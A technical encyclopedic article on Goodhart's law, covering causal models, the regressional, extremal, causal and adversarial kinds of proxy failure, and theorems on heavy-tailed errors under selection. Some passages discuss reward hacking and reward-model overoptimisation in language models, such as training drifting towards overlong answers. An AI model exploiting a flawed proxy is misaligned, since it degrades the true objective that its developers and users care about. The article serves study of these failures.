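# Goodhart's law in causal models: how a proxy fails, when each kind of failure arises, and how large the loss can be

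## Proxies, goals and causal models

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measures once people or machines optimise it. Economists, social scientists and researchers in artificial intelligence now apply it to a family of failures in which someone wants one quantity, the goal G, to be high but cannot observe it well enough to guide decisions by it. They instead push up a second quantity, the proxy M, which has been correlated with G until then. For example, a school may want pupils to understand mathematics (G) and reward its teachers for exam marks (M).

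Goodhart stated the idea in 1975, in a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. He was thinking of money-supply figures, which had stopped predicting incomes and prices once central banks targeted them. Takeda and Ueda quote page 116 of the paper, where he writes that a regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it in order to control something. He does not seem to have meant it as much of a law. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a post on a central banking blog, reproduces a first-person account without naming its origin. In that account, he calls the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

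The best-known wording came two decades later, from outside economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded this in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities, as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes students less and less as everybody comes to expect one.

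Goodhart's sentence is about a relation between two quantities, and Strathern's is about the usefulness of one of them. Neither states whether the goal ends up lower or explains why the relation breaks down. Both involve an action, since somebody applies pressure or sets a target. Predicting the effect of an action requires a causal model, because a correlation alone is not enough.

### Structural causal models

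Causal modelling goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, and Judea Pearl's work has shaped much of its modern form. A structural causal model is a list of variables with a rule for producing each of them:

X := f(direct causes of X, N)

N is a random term for every influence on X that the model leaves out. The function f is the mechanism of X, which turns the direct causes and N into a value. The sign := marks an assignment, as in a computer program, so the right-hand side produces the left and not the other way round. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) points out that an ordinary equals sign would lose this asymmetry. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the list into a graph. The definition in *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference* (2018) adds two common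 requirements, that the graph has no loops and that the random terms are independent of one another.

Take a town with 100 restaurant kitchens, half of them clean. The goal is cleanliness (G = 1 for a clean kitchen, 0 for a dirty one) and the proxy is a hygiene certificate in the window (M = 1 or 0). An inspector visits every kitchen and judges four in five correctly. The model has two lines:

G := 1 if N₁ ≤ 0.5, otherwise 0

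M := G if N₂ ≤ 0.8, otherwise 1 − G

N₁ and N₂ are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. Cleanliness has no cause inside the model, and the certificate has one, which is cleanliness. On average the two lines produce these kitchens:

| | Certificate | No certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 | 10 |
| Dirty | 10 | 40 |

### Selection and intervention

A diner who eats only where she sees a certificate is selecting: she chooses among existing kitchens by their proxy value and changes none of them. Of the 50 kitchens with a certificate, 40 are clean, so

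E[G | M = 1] = 40/50 = 0.8

where E stands for the average and the bar for "among the cases in which". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe selection with a threshold. A regulator picks a number c and permits only those states of the world in which M is at least c.

Suppose now that the town council notices how clean the certified kitchens are and prints a certificate for every window in town. This is an intervention, do(M = 1): the council sets the variable from outside and thereby cuts it off from its usual causes. On paper, one strikes out the line for M, writes M := 1 in its place and erases the arrow into M. All other lines stay as they were, a condition that *Interventionist Counterfactuals on Causal Teams* (2019) makes explicit. Since M never appeared in the line for G,

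E[G | do(M = 1)] = 0.5

The council expected 80 clean kitchens but still has 50. Observing that a variable has a certain value and setting it to that value are "fundamentally different" operations (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*).

The counts alone would not have warned the council. Imagine a second town that gives out certificates by lottery, each with a free cleaning course attached, so that the arrow runs from M to G:

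M := 1 if N₂ ≤ 0.5, otherwise 0

G := M if N₁ ≤ 0.8, otherwise 1 − M

This town has the same table of counts (40, 10, 10, 40), so looking for certificates works equally well for a diner in either town. But if the second council gives every kitchen a certificate along with the course, E[G | do(M = 1)] is 0.8, and 30 more kitchens become clean. Counting more kitchens can't distinguish the two models, because they differ only in what they predict will happen when someone intervenes.

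Few decision-makers can set a proxy directly. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, therefore separates the variable a person acts on from the measurement they later use to judge the goal. For example, a headteacher sets the timetable and uses marks to judge pupils' understanding. The do-operator applies to the timetable in the same way, and the outcome depends on which arrows lead from the timetable to the marks and which lead to the pupils' understanding.

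### Four outcomes

People may mean quite different things when they blame Goodhart's law for a measure's failure. One is collapse, where the correlation between proxy and goal weakens or vanishes under optimisation. Goodhart's own sentence describes this outcome, and Manheim and Garrabrant base their definition of a Goodhart effect on it.

The overestimate is the goal value predicted from the proxy minus the value obtained. Regret is the best attainable goal value minus the value obtained. Mateusz's definition of failure requires both, meaning that the change in the goal falls short of what the decision-maker expected and a different intervention would have been better.

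Harm means that the goal ends lower than it was before optimisation. Machine learning researchers often have this kind of failure in mind. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Skalse and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases in which optimising an imperfect proxy strictly lowers performance on the true objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises Goodhart's law as a theorem about an agent so capable at maximising its proxy that it does worse than an uninformed policy that merely keeps things at their present level. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives a more severe version, in which the proxy omits features that matter to the goal and optimisation can give up arbitrarily much of them for an arbitrarily small gain in the proxy.

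The four come apart easily, even in toy cases.

| Case | Collapse | Overestimate | Regret | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diner eats only at certified kitchens | yes, among the kitchens she picks | 0 | 0.2 | none |
| A council prints certificates for every kitchen | yes | 0.3 | 0.2 | none |
| A grower picks the heaviest of ten pumpkins on a scale that reads 2 kg too high | no | 2 kg | 0 | none |
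| A school drills every pupil for the exam | no | 4.5 points | at least 2 points | 2 points |

The diner's case is the least harmful kind of collapse. Every kitchen she visits has a certificate, so certificates no longer help her tell those kitchens apart. She still gets the 0.8 she predicted, which is better than the 0.5 she would get by eating at random. Her regret is 0.2 because someone who knew which kitchens were clean would get 1. The council's regret depends on what else it could have done. The figure in the table is based on the assumption that the money spent on printing would have paid for cleaning 20 dirty kitchens. The grower trusts the scale and is wrong about the weight by 2 kg, but still takes home the right pumpkin.

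In the school's case, drilling raises every pupil's exam mark by 5 points and lowers every pupil's understanding by 2 points. In earlier years, each extra exam point was associated with half a point more understanding, so the school expected understanding to rise by 2.5 points, but it fell by 2. Adding a constant to one variable and subtracting a constant from another does not change their correlation, so a school that monitored only the correlation between marks and understanding across pupils would not detect the loss.

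If the decision-maker could have left things alone, the best attainable value is at least the starting value, so regret is at least as large as harm. A decision-maker who expected an improvement and got harm has overestimated the result by more than the harm. Regret and overestimation can also occur without harm, as in the council's case, where the number of clean kitchens stayed at 50.

### Garrabrant's four kinds

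The outcomes describe the damage but not how it came about. To explain how, most authors start from a classification by the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant, which his paper with Manheim develops further. Garrabrant and his readers illustrated it with basketball, where the goal is playing ability and the proxy is height.

- Regressional: the proxy contains noise, so whoever selects for the proxy selects for the noise too. Height does help, but the best player of the day stood 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer would probably play worse than he did.
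- Extremal: at extreme values the proxy may relate to the goal in another way than it did in the ordinary range. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: somebody intervenes on a proxy that does not cause the goal. A coach who puts the team in high heels gets taller players, who are also slower and hurt their feet.
- Adversarial: other agents with aims of their own learn which proxy counts and work on it. Players who hope for a professional contract overstate their height.

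Height helps in basketball because a long frame helps, and heels increase a player's measured height without lengthening the frame. The coach who uses heels therefore intervenes on measured height, which is an effect of the frame and not a cause of playing well. The heels also have a side effect on speed. Any claim about do(M = m) depends on exactly how someone sets M to m.

On Manheim and Garrabrant's account, selection is enough to produce the regressional and extremal kinds, while the causal kind requires the regulator to intervene and the adversarial kind requires a second agent. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* uses the basketball example to argue that the regressional kind "isn't Goodhart". The answer depends largely on whether one looks at regret or harm. A scout who picks the tallest candidate will often miss the best one, which is regret. But as long as taller candidates tend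 to be better players, the pick is still better on average than a random candidate, so there is no harm.

### An agent with adjustable parameters

Diners and councils make one choice. Training a machine-learning system takes a long series of small adjustments, and Fronsdal (2024), in *A Model of Goodhart’s Law*, adapts the causal account to that situation. The model has an agent whose behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. Around the agent lies an environment, which may be any causal model whatever. Fronsdal first rewrites the environment so that all its randomness sits in variables without causes of their own. This is always possible: for each variable one draws a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and reads off the corresponding quantile of that variable's distribution, given its direct causes. (N₁ and N₂ in the kitchens are random numbers of this sort.)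 Let W stand for all these random environment variables together. Goal and proxy then depend on both the agent and the environment:

goal = G(θ, W), proxy = M(θ, W)

An arrow may also run between the proxy and the goal, in either direction. Training changes θ to raise the proxy's average over W, and the question is how the goal's average changes as this happens.

At any given θ there is one direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the average proxy fastest. This is the proxy's gradient, ∇M. The goal has a gradient too, ∇G, and usually a different one. Optimisation efficiency is the cosine of the angle between them:

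efficiency = (∇M · ∇G) / (‖∇M‖ ‖∇G‖)

The dot stands for the scalar product and the double bars for the length of a gradient. Consider a school with two parameters, hours of teaching and hours of exam drill, where an hour of either adds one point to the average mark. The proxy's gradient is then (1, 1). Efficiency depends on what the two activities do for understanding:

| Effect on the goal of one more hour of teaching, of drill | Angle | Efficiency |
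|---|---|---|
| +2, +2 | 0° | 1 |
| +1, 0 | 45° | 0.71 |
| +1, −1 | 90° | 0 |
| +1, −3 | 117° | −0.45 |
| −1, −1 | 180° | −1 |

A small step of length s along the proxy's gradient changes the goal by about s × ‖∇G‖ × efficiency. At an efficiency of 1, the goal gains as much as it could from any step of that length. At 0.71, it gains 71 per cent of that maximum, and the missing 29 per cent is regret. At 0, marks rise but understanding doesn't change, to a first approximation. Below 0, each further step reduces understanding. Fronsdal also defines optimisation pressure as efficiency multiplied by the length of the vector along which the optimiser moves. By the post's definitions, the cosine is efficiency, although one sentence describes it as pressure.

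Efficiency depends on the units of the parameters. If the school counts drill in half-hours, the 90° row becomes an angle of 53° and an efficiency of 0.6, because the steepest way up the proxy now contains less drill for each hour of teaching. Efficiency is therefore a property of a particular procedure for adjusting particular parameters, not a fixed property of the proxy and goal. It also shrinks in large systems. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0 with a variance of 1/d, so with a million parameters a typical chance value is about 0.001, and an efficiency of 0.01 is ten times that. Because random directions have a cosine near 0 in large systems, Fronsdal expects efficiency to drift towards 0 near the top of the proxy, assuming that the proxy's gradient there points in a roughly random direction.

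A proxy's efficiency can be very different from its correlation with the goal. Suppose the agent has a single parameter θ, the proxy is M = θ + W and the goal is G = −θ + W, where W varies across environments. For any fixed θ, the correlation between M and G across environments is exactly 1. But raising θ raises M and lowers G, so efficiency is −1, and optimising the proxy reduces the goal from the first step. If instead M = θ + W₁ and G = θ + W₂, with W₁ and W₂ independent, the correlation at any fixed θ is 0 and efficiency is 1. The proxy then gives no information about which environments are good, but optimising it raises the goal as fast as optimising the goal directly.

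## Choosing by a noisy test score

A company has 1,000 applicants for one job. It wants ability (G) and gives everybody a test (M), but the result also depends on luck (X), such as a question that happened to suit or a bad night's sleep. Suppose that ability and luck are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

G := N₁

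X := N₂

M := G + X

This is the simplest case of what Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart. The graph is G → M ← X. Authors disagree about whether noise counts as a causal failure because the company only selects and does not intervene on any variable.

In the whole pool, able applicants are no luckier than the others. Among those who scored exactly 4, the abler applicants were less lucky, because someone with an ability of 3 needed only one point of luck to reach that score, while someone with an ability of 1 needed three. Selecting on a common effect makes its causes negatively correlated, even though neither influences the other. If applicants are selected by a cut-off instead of an exact score, the correlation between ability and luck is weaker but still negative, at −0.71 among the top tenth of scorers and −0.82 among the top hundredth.

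### Normal errors

Ability and luck have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it:

E[G | M = m] = m/2

If G and X have different variances, the fraction ½ becomes Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)). The table gives average results for three pool sizes.

| Applicants | Top score | Ability of the top scorer | Ability of the best applicant | Regret |
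|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 1.42 |

With 1,000 applicants, picking the top scorer has a regret of 0.95 compared with picking the most able applicant. No rule that uses only the scores does better, because the top scorer also has the highest expected ability.

If the company predicts that the top scorer's ability equals their score, it overestimates by 2.29 on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The test is unbiased because luck averages 0 among applicants of any given ability, but the top scorer's luck is positive on average. Predicting m/2 instead removes the overestimate. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the company hires the same applicant and the regret stays the same. Correcting for noise can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than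 others. For example, an applicant who scores 3 on a precise test (error variance 0.25) has an expected ability of 2.4, while one who scores 4 on an imprecise test (error variance 3) has an expected ability of 1.

The correlation between score and ability weakens slowly, and only partly, as selection becomes stricter. It is 0.71 across the pool, 0.38 in the top tenth of scorers, 0.30 in the top hundredth and still 0.19 in the top millionth. This does not harm the company, which hires somebody more than two standard deviations above the average applicant and would have hired somebody better still from a larger pool.

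### Light and heavy tails

These reassuring results depend on how quickly large errors become rare. The tail of X is the probability P(X > x) for large x. A tail is light if it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential e^(−cx), and heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential. A normal variable that exceeds its mean by more than 4 standard deviations has less than a 1 per cent chance of exceeding it by more than 5. Under a power law with P(X > x) = 1/x³, a variable that exceeds 4 has a 51 per cent chance of exceeding 5, and one that exceeds 40 has a 93 per cent chance of exceeding 41.

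An applicant of ability g passes a cut-off m if luck adds at least m − g points to their score. The next table shows how many times more likely an applicant with G = 2 is to pass than one with G = 0.

| Tail of the error | Cut-off 10 | Cut-off 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 million | about 10⁸⁶ |
| Exponential, e^(−x) | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Power law, 1/x³ | 1.95 | 1.06 |

Raising the cut-off gives abler candidates a growing advantage if the test errors are normally distributed, but that advantage nearly disappears at high cut-offs if the errors follow a power law. In that case, anyone who passes a cut-off of 100 needed a very large lucky error, and two extra points of ability barely reduce the luck required.

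The AI safety researchers Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, turn this into a theorem. Let the error be independent of the goal. Let it also be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail: when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is. (Power laws and the log-normal distribution qualify.) Finally, let the goal have a finite mean and a tail lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor, so that for some p > 1 the ratio x^p · P(G > x) / P(X > x) goes to 0. Then

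E[G | M ≥ m] → E[G] as m → ∞

Extreme selection gives no more of the goal than picking at random. The proof divides the possible values of G into four ranges. For ordinary values, the ratio in the table tends to 1, so the cut-off leaves the mix of abilities unchanged. Very low values are already rare and need an even larger error to reach the cut-off. A fairly high ability combined with a fairly large error is much rarer than a single huge error. The highest abilities could reach the cut-off with almost no error, but the condition on the tails makes them so rare that their contribution to the average vanishes.

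By contrast, E[G | M ≥ m] grows without bound as m rises if the goal has no upper limit and the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, meaning that P(X > x + 1) / P(X > x) goes to 0 as x grows. For any level c, raising the cut-off makes applicants with G above c + 1 arbitrarily more likely to pass than those with G below c, so the average G among those who pass eventually exceeds c.

A heavy-tailed error does not cause failure if the goal's tail is heavier still. The theorem then applies with the two variables swapped, so strict selection finds people with extraordinary ability and ordinary luck. If the goal's tail is sufficiently heavy and the error averages 0, the expected gap between score and ability shrinks to 0 as the score rises. Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided", since an inexact metric must diverge from the goal in the tail,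 is therefore right for normal variables but not for all distributions.

If luck is independent of ability, selection also cannot lower average ability, whatever the tails. Fix luck at some value x. Passing the cut-off then requires G ≥ m − x, and a minimum requirement on ability cannot lower its average. Since this holds for every x, the selected group is at least as good on average as the pool.

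### Too strict a cut-off

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same additive model but study the correlation between M and G among the top fraction α of candidates. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if this correlation goes to 0 and a strong one if it turns negative.

Their easiest case has a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error, P(X > x) = e^(−λx). The proof takes only a few lines. For a cut-off m of at least 1, a candidate with goal g gets over with probability

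e^(−λ(m − g)) = e^(−λm) · e^(λg)

Only the factor e^(−λm) contains the cut-off, and it is the same for everybody. Raising m therefore removes the same proportion of candidates at every value of g, and the average goal of those who remain does not change (it is about 0.90 if λ = 10). The exponential distribution is also memoryless, so however much luck a candidate needed to reach the cut-off, the expected surplus beyond it is 1/λ. This makes the surplus unrelated to g, and the correlation is exactly 0.

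With a power-law error it does cost something. Take the same goal and let P(X > x) = (0.1/x)³ for x above 0.1. This proxy looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.96. For cut-offs from 1.1 upwards, the integral for the average goal reduces to

E[G | M ≥ m] = m / (2m − 1)

which falls as m rises.

| Candidates kept | Average goal | Correlation of M and G among them |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.50 | 0.96 |
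| top 30% | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| top 15% | 0.91 | −0.11 |
| top 8% | 0.92 | −0.29 |
| 1 in 560 | 0.75 | −0.17 |
| 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 | −0.11 |
| 1 in 89,000 | 0.56 | −0.04 |

The correlation turns negative because power-law errors overshoot a higher threshold by more on average. In this example, an error that exceeds x does so by x/2 on average. To score above m, a candidate with G = 0 needs an error of at least m and overshoots by m/2 on average, whereas one with G = 1 needs only m − 1 and overshoots by less. Among candidates who score above m, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores. But the sign of the correlation is a poor guide to when to stop raising the cutoff, because it is already negative at the top 15 per cent, while the average goal continues to rise until about the top 8 per cent.

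El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough stopping point. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal in the whole pool, keeping a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.99 does not justify going below the top 14 per cent, and safely choosing the top 1 per cent takes a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are not general limits. With normal errors, there is no such stopping point. In the power-law example, following the rule means stopping at the top 30 per cent, where the average goal is 0.84, although going on to the top 8 per cent gives 0.92.

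When goal and error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail, as in Thomas and Kwa's theorem. The correlation among the top candidates goes to 1 if the goal has the heavier tail and becomes negative if the error does. The negative correlation can require very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plots, the problem starts only when about one candidate in four million remains. El-Mhamdi and Hoang have no proof for log-normal errors, but their numerical calculations show the average goal rising, falling and then rising again, a result they treat with caution. Thomas and Kwa's theorem implies that the second rise cannot last, because a log-normal error is subexponential and the goal is bounded.

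Averaging many independent evaluations does not remove a heavy tail from the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an average is as heavy-tailed as its worst component, because one extreme error can make the whole average extreme. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* proposes averaging because averages tend towards a normal distribution, but this holds in the middle of the distribution, not in the far tail. A median does better. If three independent graders have errors whose tails fall like 1/x³, the median is badly wrong only when at least two of the graders are, so its tail falls like 1/x⁶.

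### Errors that depend on the goal

Choosing by a noisy test score can cause harm if the error depends on the goal, even if the measurement is unbiased at every value of the goal. Thomas and Kwa pose constructing such a case as an exercise. In one solution, fund managers' skill is distributed symmetrically around 0, with its density falling off exponentially on both sides. A manager with positive skill g earns a return of g. One with negative skill g earns either g² or 2g − g², depending on a coin toss. At a skill of −10, the return is either 100 or −120, which averages to the manager's skill of −10.

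An investor now picks only managers who returned at least 100. A manager can reach that through a skill of 100 or more, with probability ½e^(−100), or by having a skill of −10 or worse and winning the toss, with probability ¼e^(−10), or about 1 in 88,000. Nearly all the managers picked are therefore gamblers who won the toss, and their average skill is −11, compared with 0 for a manager picked at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that requiring equal variance isn't enough either. In their worst case, the error has mean 0 and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is slightly thicker where the goal is worse, and the average goal among the selected falls to minus infinity.

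Dependence between the goal and the error can also do damage without heavy tails. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes a standard normal goal, with an error of standard deviation 2 for candidates between −1 and 1 and no error for the rest. If every candidate had the larger error, independently of the goal, the average goal of those selected would grow without limit as m/5. But when exceptional candidates are measured perfectly, they no longer get the lucky errors that carry mediocre candidates over the cut-off. The average then approaches 1, because the candidates nearest to 1 need the least luck within the noisy band. The comment incorrectly gives this limit as 0.

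Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically, in two families. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. For large m,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume that the goal has the larger variance, which guarantees that a + c, the covariance between the goal and the proxy, is positive. The formula therefore means that when everything is jointly normal, selecting on any positively correlated proxy can increase the goal without limit. The correlation between the two among the selected still goes to 0, and they call this combination benign.

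Their abstract makes the broader claim that dependence does not change the nature of the effect if goal and error both have light tails. The example from the comment contradicts this, even under their assumption about the variances if the noisy band is narrowed to between −0.1 and 0.1. That lowers the error's variance to about 0.32 and the limiting average goal to 0.1. So the result holds for jointly normal variables, but not for light-tailed variables in general.

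In the second family, the goal is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the error depends on it so that large errors come with small values of the goal. The error's marginal distribution is a power law, P(X > x) = (η/x)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error. As the cut-off m rises, the average goal among the selected shrinks like (η/m)^(b−1). For η = 1, b = 3 and a cut-off of 30, it is about 1/900, compared with 1 in the pool. With the lighter tail of b = 4, it is about 1/27,000. Lighter tails increase the loss here, the reverse of the pattern under independence, because of the particular way this construction ties the error to the goal. When η is small and b is above 3, the proxy is almost perfectly correlated with the goal before selection.

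### What "strong" means

Majka and El-Mhamdi define four classes. There is no Goodhart effect if the proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum. The effect is benign if the goal approaches its maximum even though its correlation with the proxy fades, weak if the goal's average stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if the goal approaches its minimum. "Weak" and "strong" had other meanings in the 2024 paper, and Thomas and Kwa use a third set of terms.

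| As selection becomes stricter | Thomas and Kwa | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average goal rises without limit and the correlation fades | no failure | very weak | benign |
| The average goal levels off above the pool's average but short of its maximum | no name | weak | weak |
| The average goal rises, then returns to the pool's average | catastrophic | strong | weak |
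| The average goal falls to its minimum | impossible if the error is independent | infinite, if there is no minimum | strong |

In 2024, "strong" thus meant a negative correlation among the top candidates, but in 2025 it meant that the goal was at its minimum. In the power-law example above, a strong effect in the 2024 sense takes the average goal from 0.92 back to its starting value of 0.50, so the regret is large but there is no harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi blur this distinction when they credit the earlier paper with showing that heavy-tailed errors drive the goal to 0, but its theorems for independent errors cannot show this.

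The word "catastrophic" can be misread in a similar way. One commenter objected that ending up no worse than without optimisation "isn't very bad", and that an AI company might take comfort from the theorem. One of the post's authors replied that the word was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing an old skill while learning a new one. The author added that the starting point can itself be bad, and that training a model for good behaviour has failed if it leaves the model no better than before.

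### Whether the strong regime is the default

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the strong regime is "a plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. In this regime, the correlation is negative and the goal declines as optimisation goes on. The paper argues that avoiding it requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. Human preferences are complex and a proxy leaves many aspects of them unconstrained, so the error can grow in many directions and is unlikely to meet this condition. Nobody can check whether it does, because nobody can write the goal down. The paper concludes that developers need to fix a limit on optimisation in advance.

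The condition on the tails is too strict. If the error in the company's test has a standard deviation of 3, its tail is much thicker than that of ability. E[G | M = m] is then m/10, which rises slowly but without limit. For independent errors, the expected goal rises without limit as long as the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, even if it is thicker than the goal's.

The point about many directions is stronger. Adding up many small independent errors widens the spread without making the tail heavy, but the sum is as heavy-tailed as its heaviest-tailed part, and more parts make it more likely that at least one is heavy-tailed. Heavy tails are therefore a real possibility, but this doesn't show that they are the usual case, and if the tails really are unknowable, nobody can call any one regime the default. Not knowing the tails is a reason to be cautious about extreme optimisation,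 and this weaker claim is probably enough to support the paper's recommendation.

The limited evidence is mixed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) extend the theorem to language models trained on a reward model, a network that learns from human ratings to score answers. They prove that under heavy-tailed errors, the usual penalty for straying from the original model (the KL penalty) doesn't prevent the failure. But when they searched for extreme scores in actual reward models, the tails they measured were consistent with light-tailed error. They add that heavy-tailed distributions are common elsewhere.

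El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system that shows a user 100 items in turn, while the user's taste drifts towards items they have already seen. The test used to choose among versions of the system underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions, test score and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true satisfaction score of only 986, while the best version reached 56,539. The test's errors looked heavy-tailed. The simulation is a toy, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang say it is not compelling evidence about practice.

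The error in the simulation comes from a wrong assumption about the user, not from random noise added to a sound measurement. The assumption did little damage for most versions of the system but a great deal for the winning version. A review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes the same objection to the additive model in general. Smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with more lifelike dummies than people. Independent noise describes that change poorly.

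## Pushing a proxy beyond the range in which it was learned

The world of lifelike dummies is an example of Garrabrant's extremal kind of failure. Every mechanism in the causal model stays the same, but optimisation moves the variables to values where nobody has observed how the proxy relates to the goal. Garrabrant counts a case as extremal only if the proxy left its usual range because somebody was optimising it.

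### An oversimplified model or a change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, model insufficiency, the same relation between proxy and goal holds everywhere, but people have approximated it with a simpler one that fits only where they had data.

Answer length is an example. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, suggest that a reward model may infer that longer answers are always better because they were better in its training data. Let L be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and suppose that quality follows

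G := 6L − L²

Raters have seen only answers of up to 200 words, spread evenly over that range. The best straight line through their ratings becomes the proxy:

M := 4L + 0.67

Up to 200 words the line is never wrong by more than 0.67, and proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99.

| Length in words | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 200 | 8.7 | 8 |
| 300 | 12.7 | 9 |
| 500 | 20.7 | 5 |
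| 600 | 24.7 | 0 |

The rated answers had an average quality of 4.67, so optimisation causes harm beyond about 510 words. At 600 words, the overestimate is 24.7 and the regret is 9.

The second route is a change of regime, where the relation itself differs on the two sides of some boundary a:

G := M + x if M ≤ a, and M + y if M > a

Manheim and Garrabrant take their examples from wind measurement. An instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure, and wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. Robert Wadlow's height is probably another example, since it resulted from a pituitary disorder rather than ordinary growth.

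In a structural causal model, a formula with two branches is still one mechanism, so neither route changes the model. The routes differ in what a developer can learn from the existing data. With enough precise ratings of short answers, a developer could discover that the line bends, but no number of observations below a would give any information about y.

Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for a change of regime produces a milder failure than they describe. With x = 0, y = −10 and a = 20, the goal climbs to 20 as the proxy rises, drops to 10 at the boundary, then climbs again and passes its old maximum once the proxy exceeds 30. The damage lasts only if the slope changes as well as the level.

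### Two correlated variables in a disc

Garrabrant's mathematical example does not depend on a faulty model. The proxy and the goal each start with a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. Discarding every point outside a circle of radius 5 around the origin removes only about one point in 5,000, so the correlation is still 0.80.

For moderate values of the proxy M, the average goal is 0.8M, as with noisy test scores. But the circle also limits the goal to √(25 − M²), which falls as the proxy rises. The line and the circle meet where 0.8M = √(25 − M²), at a proxy of 3.9 and a goal of 3.1.

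| Proxy | 0.8 × proxy | Highest goal inside the circle | Average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 4.58 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 4.00 | 2.39 |
| 3.65 | 2.92 | 3.42 | 2.71 |
| 3.9 | 3.12 | 3.13 | 2.65 |
| 4.5 | 3.60 | 2.18 | 1.98 |
| 4.9 | 3.92 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |

The average goal peaks slightly earlier, at a proxy of about 3.65, because the circle already cuts off the best points there. After that it falls to 0. (Garrabrant writes the boundary as U² + V² < n and puts the end point at U = n, but a circle with that equation ends at √n.)

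At a proxy of 5, the decision-maker expected a goal of 4 and got 0, an overestimate of 4. The regret is 5, because the circle contains a point with a goal of 5 and a proxy of 0. There is no harm, since the average goal started at 0. Stopping at a proxy of 3.65 would have kept a goal of 2.71.

How soon this matters depends on the optimiser. Drawing points at random and keeping the one with the highest proxy is fairly safe, because about one draw in 14,000 exceeds 3.65 and about one in 40 trillion exceeds 4.9. An optimiser that can construct points directly can go straight to the edge. Stopping early avoids the loss, as do quantilisers, which choose at random among high-scoring options instead of taking the top one.

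### Negative efficiency as a test

*A Model of Goodhart's Law* proposes a formal condition for the extremal kind of failure, which is that optimisation efficiency is negative throughout some stretch of training, from T₁ to T₂. The long answers meet this condition because, if length is the only parameter, efficiency is 1 up to 300 words and −1 from there on. Fronsdal's small neural network also meets it, since its errors on new data grow while it keeps fitting its training data.

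Fronsdal's first example of an extremal mechanism, however, does not meet the condition. It is a camera that cannot register anything above a certain brightness. Suppose an engineer wants a bright lamp and adjusts its power θ by the camera's reading:

G := θ

M := G if G ≤ 100, otherwise 100

Below 100, efficiency is 1. Above 100, the reading no longer responds to θ, so the proxy's gradient is zero and the cosine becomes 0/0, which Fronsdal sets to 0. In a real camera the reading would still fluctuate slightly, and an optimiser that followed these fluctuations would move in random directions, with an average efficiency of about 0. The lamp stops getting brighter but doesn't get systematically dimmer, so there is regret without harm. A condition that requires the goal to fall doesn't cover this case.

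Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for a change of regime also doesn't meet the condition of negative efficiency, because efficiency is 1 on both sides of the boundary and there is no gradient at the drop itself. However, an agent whose single parameter raises the proxy and lowers the goal meets the condition from the first step, before anything is extreme. Negative efficiency is therefore a good sign that the goal is currently falling, but it doesn't distinguish an extremal failure from any other.

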